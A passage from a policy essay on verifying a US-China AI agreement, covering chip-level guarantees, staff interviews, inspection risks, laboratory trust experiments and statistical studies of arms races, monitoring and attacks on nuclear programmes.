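Some chips could send inspectors information about themselves. For example, a chip's response time to signals from servers around the world might show roughly where it is, so inspectors would not need to enter the building. They could trust the chip's reports only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies it. Scher and Thiergart expect that protecting the key would require more secure chips than today's.

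A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds a second processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. This second processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the work its owner has declared, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips.

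Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security chips would be secure enough, and warn that even a published design could contain a hidden weakness. They suggest that rivals design the device together, or that each builds its own processor for it and the device locks if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Such testing would be useful but insufficient by itself, because one compromised device might let someone copy a powerful model out of the system.

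Hardware that can restrict a chip creates another danger. Aarne and Petrie point out that a deliberate flaw in the part that licenses chips to operate could let one group of countries restrict another's chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A government that feared its data centres might stop working in a crisis could find such a device more threatening than a visit from inspectors. A device that can only report is probably safer, in terms of the risk of war, than one that can also switch chips off.

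### Asking the people who work there

A large AI project needs many people, and some of them may know about a violation that no instrument can detect. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Both have precedents and need no new technology. They could also reveal a hidden site, which inspectors at declared sites would miss.

It is unclear how well whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would work. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people can lie. An agreement could require a state to let inspectors talk to staff in private, but convincing them that it was safe to speak would be harder. Both would probably work better in open societies, so they might expose one side more than the other.

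The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence of compliance, while a well-documented report could be strong evidence of cheating. Inspectors would still need to confirm the report, because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. Someone might also come forward in the first week, or only after the response window has closed.

People are also the hardest source of information to limit. A sensor can be limited to detecting whether a chip has moved, but an engineer may know the model's design, its military uses and the names of colleagues who could be bribed. Contact with staff also gives spies a chance to recruit them, which is one reason the misuse of inspections in Iraq still matters. Agreeing on narrow questions in advance would reduce this risk but not remove it.

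### Are the targets already known?

Inspections could contribute to war most directly by helping the inspectors' government choose targets. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is small, because a superintelligence project would need massive data centres that rivals could easily observe by satellite and other national means, so inspectors would be confirming what their government already knew.

They assert this without showing it, but it is plausible for the largest commercial sites, which have conspicuous buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. It is less plausible for sites that a government is trying to hide, as Scher and Thiergart's doubts about detecting covert data centres suggest. A requirement to declare every site would therefore add little risk for well-known sites but a lot for secret ones, which are where a rival most needs reassurance.

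An attacker also needs more than an address. Inspectors could learn which hall holds the newest chips, where the backup power is and how guards control access. Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspections of this kind can help an adversary plan wartime strikes or peacetime sabotage. Inspections are likely to add more to the risk of sabotage than to the risk of bombing, because covert sabotage would probably require such details, while a missile aimed at a whole building may not.

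Exposure can also make an attack less likely. During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe report that the same officials saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, because this gave them less reason to attack. Accepting inspections was easier for West Germany because the inspectors would learn little about its other forces. Admitting inspectors to an AI data centre that is also used to plan military operations would be much riskier, because they could learn about those operations.

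A third party could do the inspecting and tell the rival only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but each side would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated them.

### Packages that could reassure a rival

The set of verification measures closest to ready would suit a limit on the number of AI chips. Each side would declare its large data centres, let inspectors count the chips and install cameras, and give them chip factory records. Each side would also keep using its own satellites and spies to look for undeclared sites. This would reveal a large build-up at declared sites, or a large number of missing chips, while exposing little about models. The measures would reveal nothing about software, so they could reassure a government that mainly feared a sudden expansion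 of compute, but not one that expected a breakthrough in algorithms.

Military sites are harder to open to inspection. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases, and Coe and Vaynman argue that full access could have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. An AI agreement could make a similar exception and limit the number of chips sent to military sites. Inspectors could roughly check that number against factory records. The exception would be tolerable if the exempt chips were too few for a breakout.

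A ban on very large training runs would need further measures. Slow connections between groups of chips could show that declared data centres were unsuitable for such runs, and confidential interviews could help uncover secret data centres. This package is probably the best match for a pause like the one Gan describes, because inspectors would learn whether a rival was complying but not how good its models were. Until people have tested the equipment by trying to defeat it, nobody can say with confidence whether the package would catch the roughly one-third of cheats that Gan's example requires.

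Agreements that allow some large training runs and forbid others, or that limit what models may do, would need checks on records, code and the models themselves. Baker and colleagues think such checks are achievable, but expect that states could evade the ones that rely on chips, network taps and sensors until substantial research has been done. These checks also come closest to exposing the secrets that states most want to keep. A government that relied on them too early could miss a breakout and give its rival useful information.

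Even the simpler packages depend on a violation being large and slow. If a breakout takes thousands of chips and many months, inspectors have time to notice missing chips, ask questions and return for a second look. If better algorithms reduce it to a few weeks on a small number of chips, inspectors would have to enter far more buildings and look much more closely to give the same reassurance. Fewer governments could safely allow such inspections.

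## Experiments on monitoring and trust

Even if a government can safely admit inspectors, it may learn little from inspections about what its rival wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect an agreement to lower the risk of war partly because cooperation builds trust. That trust could be in the rival's motives, meaning a belief that it would not exploit an advantage even if it could get away with it. It could also be confidence that the rival will comply, whatever its reasons.

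Confidence that a rival is complying may be enough to keep an agreement going, since the game's one-third threshold depends only on what the rival does. Trust in the rival's motives matters when the checks stop working, when the agreement expires, or when the rival gains power in an area the agreement doesn't cover, such as drones.

### When a gesture builds trust

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks how two harmless states that mistrust each other could discover that both are harmless. Promises are not enough, because a hostile state can make them too. A gesture builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making it. Kydd concludes that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

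Offensive realists, theorists who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that any gesture can show whether a state is honest or hostile. They argue that a gesture safe enough for a nervous but honest state is also safe enough for a hostile one, and that the honest state won't risk a gesture dangerous enough to put off the hostile one.

Kydd's reply is a game with two rounds. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned it into a laboratory experiment, with these payments in the second round:

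| Type of player | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Both defect | Cooperate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
| Hostile | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

Both types lose equally if the other player exploits them, but only the hostile type gains from exploiting someone. Players know their own type and the chance, *t*, that the other is benign. The first round has the same payments multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake. A benign player should cooperate in the second round only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will, so what it learns in the first round can determine whether it does.

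Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and then trust anyone who did the same. With these payments, a hostile player gains by posing as benign only if α is less than 2*t*. A benign player is willing to risk cooperating if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any stakes if *t* is at least one half. If *t* is one third, first-round cooperation therefore identifies benign players when α is between 0.67 and 2.

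A suitable range for α exists however low the initial trust is, which is Kydd's answer to the offensive realists. But the range narrows as trust falls. At 10 per cent trust, α must be between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 15 per cent, between 0.30 and 0.43. These ranges do not overlap, so a state that misjudged the level of trust by five percentage points could choose a gesture that failed.

### Is accepting inspection a convincing gesture?

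Any state that accepts inspection reveals some secrets, and one that plans to cheat also risks getting caught. Accepting inspection is therefore evidence of honesty to the extent that the checks would hinder cheating. The table uses invented acceptance rates and an initial probability of one in three that the state is honest.

| Inspection | Honest states that accept | Would-be cheats that accept | Belief in honesty after acceptance | Belief in honesty after refusal |
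|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 90% | 80% | 36% | 20% |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 69% | 6% |
| Very intrusive | 30% | 5% | 75% | 27% |

If inspectors may only count chips at declared sites, a state with a hidden site gives up almost nothing by agreeing, so the other side learns almost nothing from its consent. If the checks are very intrusive, the few states that accept them are probably honest, but most honest states refuse for the security reasons that Coe and Vaynman describe.

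Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want checks to be limited so that nobody feels threatened, but the more limited the checks, the less a state proves about its motives by agreeing to them. A moderate check, if one exists, could be unthreatening and still show something about the motives of a state that agrees to it. A ban on fast connections between groups of chips might qualify, because it would obstruct a large training run without revealing anyone's models.

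Pressure also weakens the gesture. If refusing would bring sanctions, a would-be cheat has more reason to sign, so its signature means less.

Kydd's condition can also fail because inspection may harm a weak but honest state more than a strong and hostile one, as the case of Britain in the early 1930s suggests. The honest state could then be less willing than the hostile one to take the risk, and its refusal would make it look hostile.

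States may have other ways to reassure each other. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which a state can do so simply by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative. Earlier theorists dismissed this as cheap talk because they assumed a hostile state could do it without effort. In the model, however, hiding hostile plans takes effort. If this holds in practice, inspectors could make friendly words more credible by making secrets harder to keep, even if agreeing to the inspections proved little.

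### How people played the reassurance game

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The software paired players at random for each game. It set the chance that each player was benign at one third, one half or two thirds, and α at one of six values between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, each player saw what the other had done and guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

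Kydd's mechanism worked in the predicted direction. When first-round stakes were low (α = 0.2), benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When stakes were high (α = 2), benign players made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative moves, but few of them took the risk. A cooperative move also raised players' belief that their partner was benign more at high stakes than at low ones. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

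Benign pairs still cooperated far less than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the theory predicted that every benign pair would cooperate in the second round. Even in the best combination, with high trust and α at 1, only 54 per cent did. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

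Some players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating was the better choice, given how other participants actually played. With high trust and α at 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an expected 91 cents and defecting 65. Yoder and Haynes accept that dislike of risk may explain part of this. But in those conditions, benign players who defected also guessed the other player's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Players did not improve with practice, although each session lasted between 24 and 43 games.

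Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have. If they are right, whether a gesture such as opening a data centre reassures a rival will depend partly on who governs the rival at the time. Such gestures will also work least well when trust is low, which is when states most need them.

### Compliance under control

The players in that experiment could make gestures but could not check on each other. Other researchers have studied how trust changes when people comply under some kind of control, and many of their results are discouraging.

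There is a rational reason to expect this. If a rival keeps its promise under inspection, it may be doing so because of the inspectors. Suppose one state in three is honest and always complies. The others have a 95 per cent chance of complying each year under inspection and a 50 per cent chance without it. The table shows what a government should believe after one year of compliance.

| | With inspection | Without inspection |
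|---|---|---|
| Belief that the rival is honest | 34% | 50% |
| Confidence that it will comply next year on the same terms | 97% | 75% |
| Confidence that it will comply next year without inspection | 67% | 75% |

Inspection makes a government much more confident that its rival is complying but adds hardly any trust in the rival's motives. If the inspectors then left, the government would be less confident of compliance than if the rival had complied without ever being inspected. In this example, many rivals would not have complied without inspection.

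People also seem to resent control. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a game in which one player, the principal, can set a minimum performance for another, the agent, before the agent decides how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings did not rise or fall steadily, which makes sense because a minimum stops the least generous agents from doing very little but discourages the others from doing more.

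The game only loosely resembles arms control. The principal imposes the minimum unilaterally, and nobody can impose one on the principal. Two states that agree to inspect each other have both admitted suspicion, so neither has much reason to feel singled out. The experiment is better evidence about inspections demanded under threat than about mutually agreed ones.

An experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) comes closer to consent. As Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes it, one player had $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second player. Passing the money tripled it to $24, which the second player could either split equally or divide by keeping $20 and returning $4. The first player gains on average by passing the money if the chance of an equal split is more than one half.

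The experimenters told some of the first players that the second player had opted for a binding contract. All of these first players passed the money on, compared with about 86 per cent of those without contracts. After two rounds, the experimenters told the players with contracts that their partner had now rejected the contract, and the proportion passing on the money fell to about 40 per cent. Among players who had never had a contract, trust did not fall in the third round.

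Two rounds of good behaviour under contract had evidently not taught the players to trust each other. But that alone cannot explain a drop to 40 per cent, well below where the players without contracts began. A partner who was willing to sign and then refuses looks like someone planning to cheat, so the experiment measures the effect of a withdrawal as well as the effect of contracts. A state that expelled inspectors would arouse the same suspicion. Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding contracts, which set expectations but let each side credit the other with good intentions. This is sensible advice for business partners but less attractive to a government that would lose its independence if the other side cheated.

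Penalties can have a similar effect to contracts. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, studied social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by contributing less but all lose if everyone does. They argue that sanctions can lead people to think others cooperate only out of self-interest. Across three experiments, people who had experienced a sanction trusted the rest of their group less than people who had not. The sanction also reduced cooperation when trust was initially high.

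The United States and China may have little trust in each other for sanctions to destroy. According to *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006), the damage sanctions do to trust also depends on how much people trust the authority that imposes them. An inspectorate that both governments considered impartial might therefore do less harm than one that either government controlled.

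Sanctions usually raise cooperation while they are in force, but in two laboratory experiments by Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), cooperation fell significantly once groups lost their system of rewards and punishments. A moral appeal to cooperate worked as well as the sanctions, and its effect was more likely to last. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that having sanctions made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve, and that people who already had sanctions supported them strongly whatever feedback they received. The researchers suggest that installing a sanctioning system can create the need for it.

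An AI agreement may thus depend on its inspectors for as long as it lasts. This would be tolerable for a permanent treaty, but it is more worrying for a temporary pause like the one Gan describes, because the two countries could reach the end of the pause having learned only that inspection works.

In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) examined records of 102 business disputes to see which firms went on working together. Clauses meant to control the partner and clauses that coordinated the partners' work both raised trust in the partner's competence. But control clauses also lowered trust in its goodwill and, on balance, made continued collaboration less likely, while coordination clauses made it more likely. This was not an experiment, so it can't rule out that firms that already distrusted each other wrote more controls into their contracts.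 Trust in a partner's competence is also not quite the same as trust that it will comply, since a partner able to keep a promise may still break it.

Even so, the distinction between control and coordination is useful for AI agreements. Chip counts are controls, while joint safety research and accident-reporting rules are closer to coordination. If states behaved like these firms, adding coordination measures to an agreement could make them more likely to keep cooperating, though it might not restore the goodwill lost through controls.

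### Mistakes and shifting power

Trust must also survive accidents and false alarms. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that sometimes reversed a player's chosen move, so a player who saw a defection could not be sure the partner had intended it.

People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible for selfish players, and cooperative strategies also earned more in those games. The successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also "forgiving", meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

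Leniency helps cooperation survive accidental defections. Suppose two players mean to cooperate for ten rounds, but each move has a 5 per cent chance of coming out as a defection. Cooperation has a 36 per cent chance of lasting all ten rounds if a single defection ends it, and about a 96 per cent chance if each player stops cooperating only after the other defects twice in a row.

A government would be lenient in this sense if it answered a first alarm by requesting access instead of imposing a penalty, but this would give a real cheat more time. In the experiment, a lenient player who is wrong loses a little money and can retaliate in the next round. A government with little time to respond might not get a next round, so leniency suits the early months of a pause much better than the late ones.

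The length of the relationship also matters. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on players caring about future rounds, but the prospect of another round can also make bargaining more wasteful. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) studies players who repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. Its model predicts more waste when another round is more likely, because a player who is about to become weaker then has more to lose from waiting. Tingley's laboratory experiments supported this prediction. The same logic applies in Powell's example of a declining state.

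*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley, 2017) describes two later experiments that measured how strongly players' skin responded to changes in bargaining power, as a sign of emotional arousal. The researchers found that people do reject offers when they expect the other side's power to grow. Yoder and Haynes cite the study as evidence that emotion may disrupt a rational response to such situations.

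These findings are a reason to prefer agreements that stop power from shifting over agreements that only bring the two sides into regular contact. If dialogue continued for years while one country pulled ahead, the other could have both a strong motive to act and ample time to consider it.

### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments compared rivals who could accept mutual inspection with rivals who could not. A war game could do this by having half the teams play an AI crisis with inspectors and half without, and giving every team a false alarm at some point. The organizers could see whether the inspected teams asked for access or attacked, and ask them separate questions about their rival's motives and compliance. No published war game on AI seems to have varied verification in this way, and no survey experiment seems to have asked citizens to judge the same AI agreement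 with and without verification.

Yoder and Haynes defend their use of students. They argue that officials are presumably more experienced in strategy, so if even students respond to costly gestures in the predicted direction, officials probably do too. The gap between theory and behaviour could also be smaller among officials for the same reason. They admit that they can't be sure of this.

Experienced decision-makers are not always more patient, however. Yoder and Haynes discuss an earlier study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, in which military officers were less willing than students to do nothing and collected less information before deciding. The officers responded to realistic scenarios instead of an abstract game, so the comparison is imperfect. But if cabinets share these habits, they might respond to an inspector's alarm faster than students would and check less first.

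Participants in the laboratory also know things that no government knows. Yoder and Haynes told their players the exact probability that the other was benign, and the players knew that the other had one fixed set of preferences. A real government contains factions that want different things, and an election or a purge can change which of them is in charge. Even at the highest stakes, an exploited player was only 67 cents worse off than if both had defected. If nearly half of benign players held back when cooperation was the better bet and they had only cents to lose, leaders who fear for their country's survival may well be harder to reassure. On the other hand, leaders have advisers and intelligence services and can take weeks to study a rival's offer, while the students had only the stated probability and one earlier move to go on.

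## Statistical studies of arms races, monitoring and conflict

Political scientists have also used records of many states over many years to compare how often conflict followed arms races, surveillance or certain kinds of treaty. These studies can test single steps of the argument, beginning with the premise that arms races are dangerous.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The first results came from *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979), which examined 99 military disputes. Of the 28 that followed a simultaneous military build-up, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). Wallace concluded that an arms race is at the very least an important early warning of war, and may play a central role in escalation.

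Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 and found a much weaker link between arms races and war. In his data, 3 of 13 disputes after an arms race became wars (23 per cent), compared with 9 of 73 others (12 per cent). Miller (2025), reviewing the debate, notes that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If one of those three disputes had ended peacefully, the rate after arms races would have been 15 per cent.

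Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the debate by testing each competing measure of an arms race with each competing list of disputes. Arms races had a positive and statistically significant association with war in every combination. One concern was that splitting the World Wars into pairs of states counts each war many times, but removing the controversial pairs made little difference. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had both classed as harmless were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. Miller accepts her conclusion that arms races and escalation are associated, though he considers Wallace's original claims far too stark.

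The five-year delay makes it harder to attribute the conflict to the arms race, because many other causes of conflict can arise between two rivals in that time.

Many earlier studies started from disputes and looked back to see whether an arms race had come first. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, object that this method leaves out races that deterred both sides from starting a dispute, so it cannot separate races that escalate from races that deter. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Of the racing pairs, 20 have a dispute and 8 of those go to war. Of the others, 60 have a dispute and 12 go to war. A dispute between racing rivals is then twice as likely to become a war (40 per cent against 20), even though the racing pairs fight fewer wars. Gibler and colleagues therefore identified arms races among long-standing rivals whether or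 not a dispute followed. They still found more disputes and more wars among the pairs that raced.

That answers the objection about deterrence but not the one about cause and effect. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it, and cancelling their arms programmes would not settle the claim. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* supports this suspicion, finding in its tests that races are most likely where states are competing over something important. It also treats an arms race as an expensive way for uncertain rivals to reveal information to each other. If that is right, inspectors could supply some of the information more cheaply,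 and an agreement might address a cause of the race as well as limit arms.

Researchers also have trouble defining an arms race. They measure growth in armed forces or military spending, but two states can both expand their armies without reacting to each other. Nioutsikos argues that work on this question has stalled because whether a mutual build-up is a race depends on the states' motives, which are hard to observe. The same difficulty would arise with AI, since a company that doubles its data centres may be racing China or trying to win customers from a domestic rival.

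The data on disputes also have faults. In *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, Gibler and Little found that the standard dataset combines two different kinds of case. Some are threats or uses of force between states. Others are included only because a government protested when another state targeted its private citizens, for example by seizing a fishing boat. Gibler and Little say that combining these cases biases most analyses of conflict. Sample (2002) also pointed out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all the early work concerned major powers, but that matters less here because the United States and China are both major powers.

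Arms races are therefore a warning sign. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that they generally keep the peace, but not to estimate how many wars would be prevented by halting them.

### Watching without consent

States in an arms race still monitor each other, and this monitoring may itself help prevent conflict. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) found that, from 1950 to 2010, pairs of states were less likely to enter disputes with many casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both had them.

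The result held after Early and Gartzke accounted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They explain it by the loss of surprise. An army that masses at a border can no longer expect to catch its victim unprepared, and a state that sees no army massing has less reason to strike first out of fear. A secret found by a spy, by contrast, is valuable only until the other side learns of the discovery and repairs the weakness, so the spy's government is tempted to use it in an attack. In their article for the Lowy Institute, they write that satellites keep working even when everyone knows about them, so governments can bargain over what the satellites show.

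However, for most of the period, only a few rich and powerful countries had satellites, and most of those also had nuclear weapons. A general measure of national power may not fully capture how much other states feared attacking these countries. The study is also about large, bloody disputes, the kind that satellites should be best at preventing.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, shortly after the study was published, was a hard test of its finding. Satellites had shown the Russian build-up for months, and Ukraine had put its own reconnaissance satellite into orbit that January. Before the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that such images show what a state is doing but not why, and that Western analysts were still unsure of Putin's motives. Afterwards they argued in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, as security cameras do. One failure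 cannot overturn a finding about averages, but it does show that a government can know almost everything about an attacker's forces and still be unable to stop the attack.

Their articles on Ukraine also describe what an aggressor may do instead of invading openly. In 2014, Russia used soldiers without insignia and other deniable methods, which gave other countries an excuse not to respond. A study that counts only high-casualty disputes would record a shift from open invasion to deniable violence as an improvement, which it may well be. The equivalent shift for AI would be fewer missile strikes and more covert sabotage.

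Satellites have also served attackers. Aaron Bateman used newly declassified documents to show that the Pentagon made reconnaissance satellites part of its effort to gain a military edge over the Soviet Union late in the Cold War, according to the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024). Early and Gartzke argue that because both sides know satellites help an attacker, the advantage is usually reflected in what states concede to each other in negotiations.

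This evidence is encouraging about transparency, but it does not show whether consent to monitoring matters. The United States and China already photograph each other's territory from orbit, so any calming effect of satellites exists without an agreement, and inspectors under an AI agreement would have to add to it.

### Ceasefires with monitors

The most relevant large body of evidence on agreed monitoring comes from the aftermath of wars. Two armies that have just stopped fighting often accept a buffer zone between them, outside observers, or a joint commission that investigates complaints. The monitors usually need both sides' consent to be there.

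In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) examined how long peace lasted after wars between states. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down in each period, given that it has lasted until then. Small differences in that risk accumulate. A hypothetical ceasefire with a 2 per cent risk of failing each month has a 30 per cent chance of surviving five years, but a 55 per cent chance if the monthly risk is 1 per cent. The method can also use ceasefires that are still holding, by counting the months they have lasted so far.

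Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions all affected how long it lasted. She expected such measures to work by changing the incentives to attack, reducing uncertainty about intentions and keeping accidents under control. Controlling accidents is directly relevant to the fear that an AI accident could look like an attack. Even without agreeing to any limit on AI, Washington and Beijing could set up a similar commission to investigate incidents.

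Her work also had to deal with selection bias, since friendly states may sign strict agreements more readily than hostile ones. Selection can also run the other way, because diplomats tend to send monitors where they expect trouble, so monitoring can coincide with conflict it did not cause.

Either kind of selection can outweigh a real effect. Suppose that half of all rival pairs are fairly friendly, with a 10 per cent chance of fighting, and half are hostile, with a 50 per cent chance. Monitors cut the risk by a fifth for every pair that accepts them, to 8 per cent for friendly pairs and 40 per cent for hostile ones. The table shows what a researcher would see in 200 pairs, 100 of them with monitors, if nobody recorded which pairs were hostile.

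| Who has monitors | Fighting among pairs with monitors | Fighting among pairs without | Apparent effect of monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 friendly pairs and 20 hostile ones | 14.4% | 42% | Risk falls by two thirds |
| 50 of each | 24% | 30% | Risk falls by a fifth |
| 20 friendly pairs and 80 hostile ones | 33.6% | 18% | Risk nearly doubles |

A researcher who could tell the friendly pairs of states from the hostile ones would compare like with like and recover the true effect. In *Peace Time*, Fortna tried to do this by accounting for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how strong each side was, among other things. She concluded that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep. This would make strong agreements look less effective than they are, but she still found that they markedly reduced the risk of another war.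 In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace*, which covers civil wars, she worked out where peacekeepers tend to go, adjusted for the difficulty of those cases, and found that peacekeeping also made an important contribution to stability.

She could not directly observe how much each government privately wanted peace. If two pairs of enemies are equally hostile, the pair that accepts a buffer zone may be the one that has already decided to stop fighting. Her controls make this less likely to explain the whole result, but they cannot rule it out. The case of the United States and China also differs because they would be accepting monitors before any war, without the exhaustion that makes ceasefires attractive.

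### Promises without inspectors

A nonaggression pact is a promise not to attack, usually with no one to check what the other side is preparing. According to Williams's summary, Mattes and Vonnahme (2010) found that these pacts predict greater peace among the states that sign them. But Germany broke the most notorious one, signed with the Soviet Union in August 1939, by invading in June 1941.

There are two theories of why states sign non-aggression pacts. In one, described by Lanoszka (2025), governments in an ongoing rivalry use a pact to raise "audience costs", the political damage they would suffer for breaking a public promise, which would help to prevent war. In the other, states use a pact to show third parties that their rivalry is already over. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts* attributes this second view to Lupu and Poast. If they are right,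 the states were already at peace when they signed, which is the friendly selection in the top row of the table. Lanoszka adds that researchers disagree about whether the pacts affect the outbreak of violence, and some find no effect.

Treaties that settle a specific issue seem to keep the peace better. Schultz and Jones found that states were less likely to clash after agreements on disputed territory, and that dividing the land in a way both sides could accept did not fully explain this. States violated simple nonaggression pacts more often, which suggests that the mere existence of a treaty does little to constrain a state, according to Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes*. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek argue that alliances should keep peace among their members for longer if the treaty combines a promise of nonaggression with procedures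 for settling disputes, joint military institutions or a permanent organization.

The AI commitments that the United States and China made in 2026 are more like an unmonitored promise than a ceasefire with observers. Even on the favourable reading of the evidence, they would be a poor guide to what a verified agreement could achieve.

### When states attack a rival's programme

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Attacks were rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, most of them during wars already under way. Including attacks that governments only considered adds cases and gives better evidence of motive. It also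 makes the data somewhat uneven, because historians learn about abandoned plans mainly from governments that open their archives.

States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two countries had fought before and if the country with the programme was authoritarian. In Fuhrmann and Kreps' published model, the coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the coefficient is a change in log-odds, the usual scale in models of rare events, a violent history multiplies the odds by about 17, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 124. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and reproduced the coefficient, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the result survives other reasonable choices about cases or controls.

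The prospect of retaliation or condemnation seemed to matter surprisingly little. In an earlier version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel sufficiently threatened. Fuhrmann's later chapter, however, describes how fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and how the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea. He acknowledges in a note that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis. With so few attacks, a real deterrent could easily fail to show up there, so the cases deserve some weight despite the regression results.

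In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to the crisis over Iran. They judged an attack less likely than the media implied, largely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities had occurred since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had already fought. No attack on Iran came for more than thirteen years, until Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Another war followed in 2026, which Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) discusses as part of a longer record of attacks on nuclear facilities. The 2025 bombing is weaker evidence against the forecast than it might seem, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile attacks in 2024, and a violent history raises the risk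 of a strike in their model.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 even though it was under international safeguards. Fuhrmann thinks that rivals can come to assume the worst and that inspections do little to reassure them, which is consistent with how the pessimistic players behaved in Yoder and Haynes' experiment. But a list of bombed facilities cannot show how well safeguards work, because it leaves out the many inspected reactors that nobody attacked. The Osiraq safeguards were also agreed between Iraq and an international agency. Israel had not agreed to them and had no obligations under them.

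For AI, the largest gap in this research is that the main dataset covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb. A nuclear arsenal therefore does not stop governments from considering such an attack, though it probably makes them more careful about carrying one out.

### Separating inspection from the agreement around it

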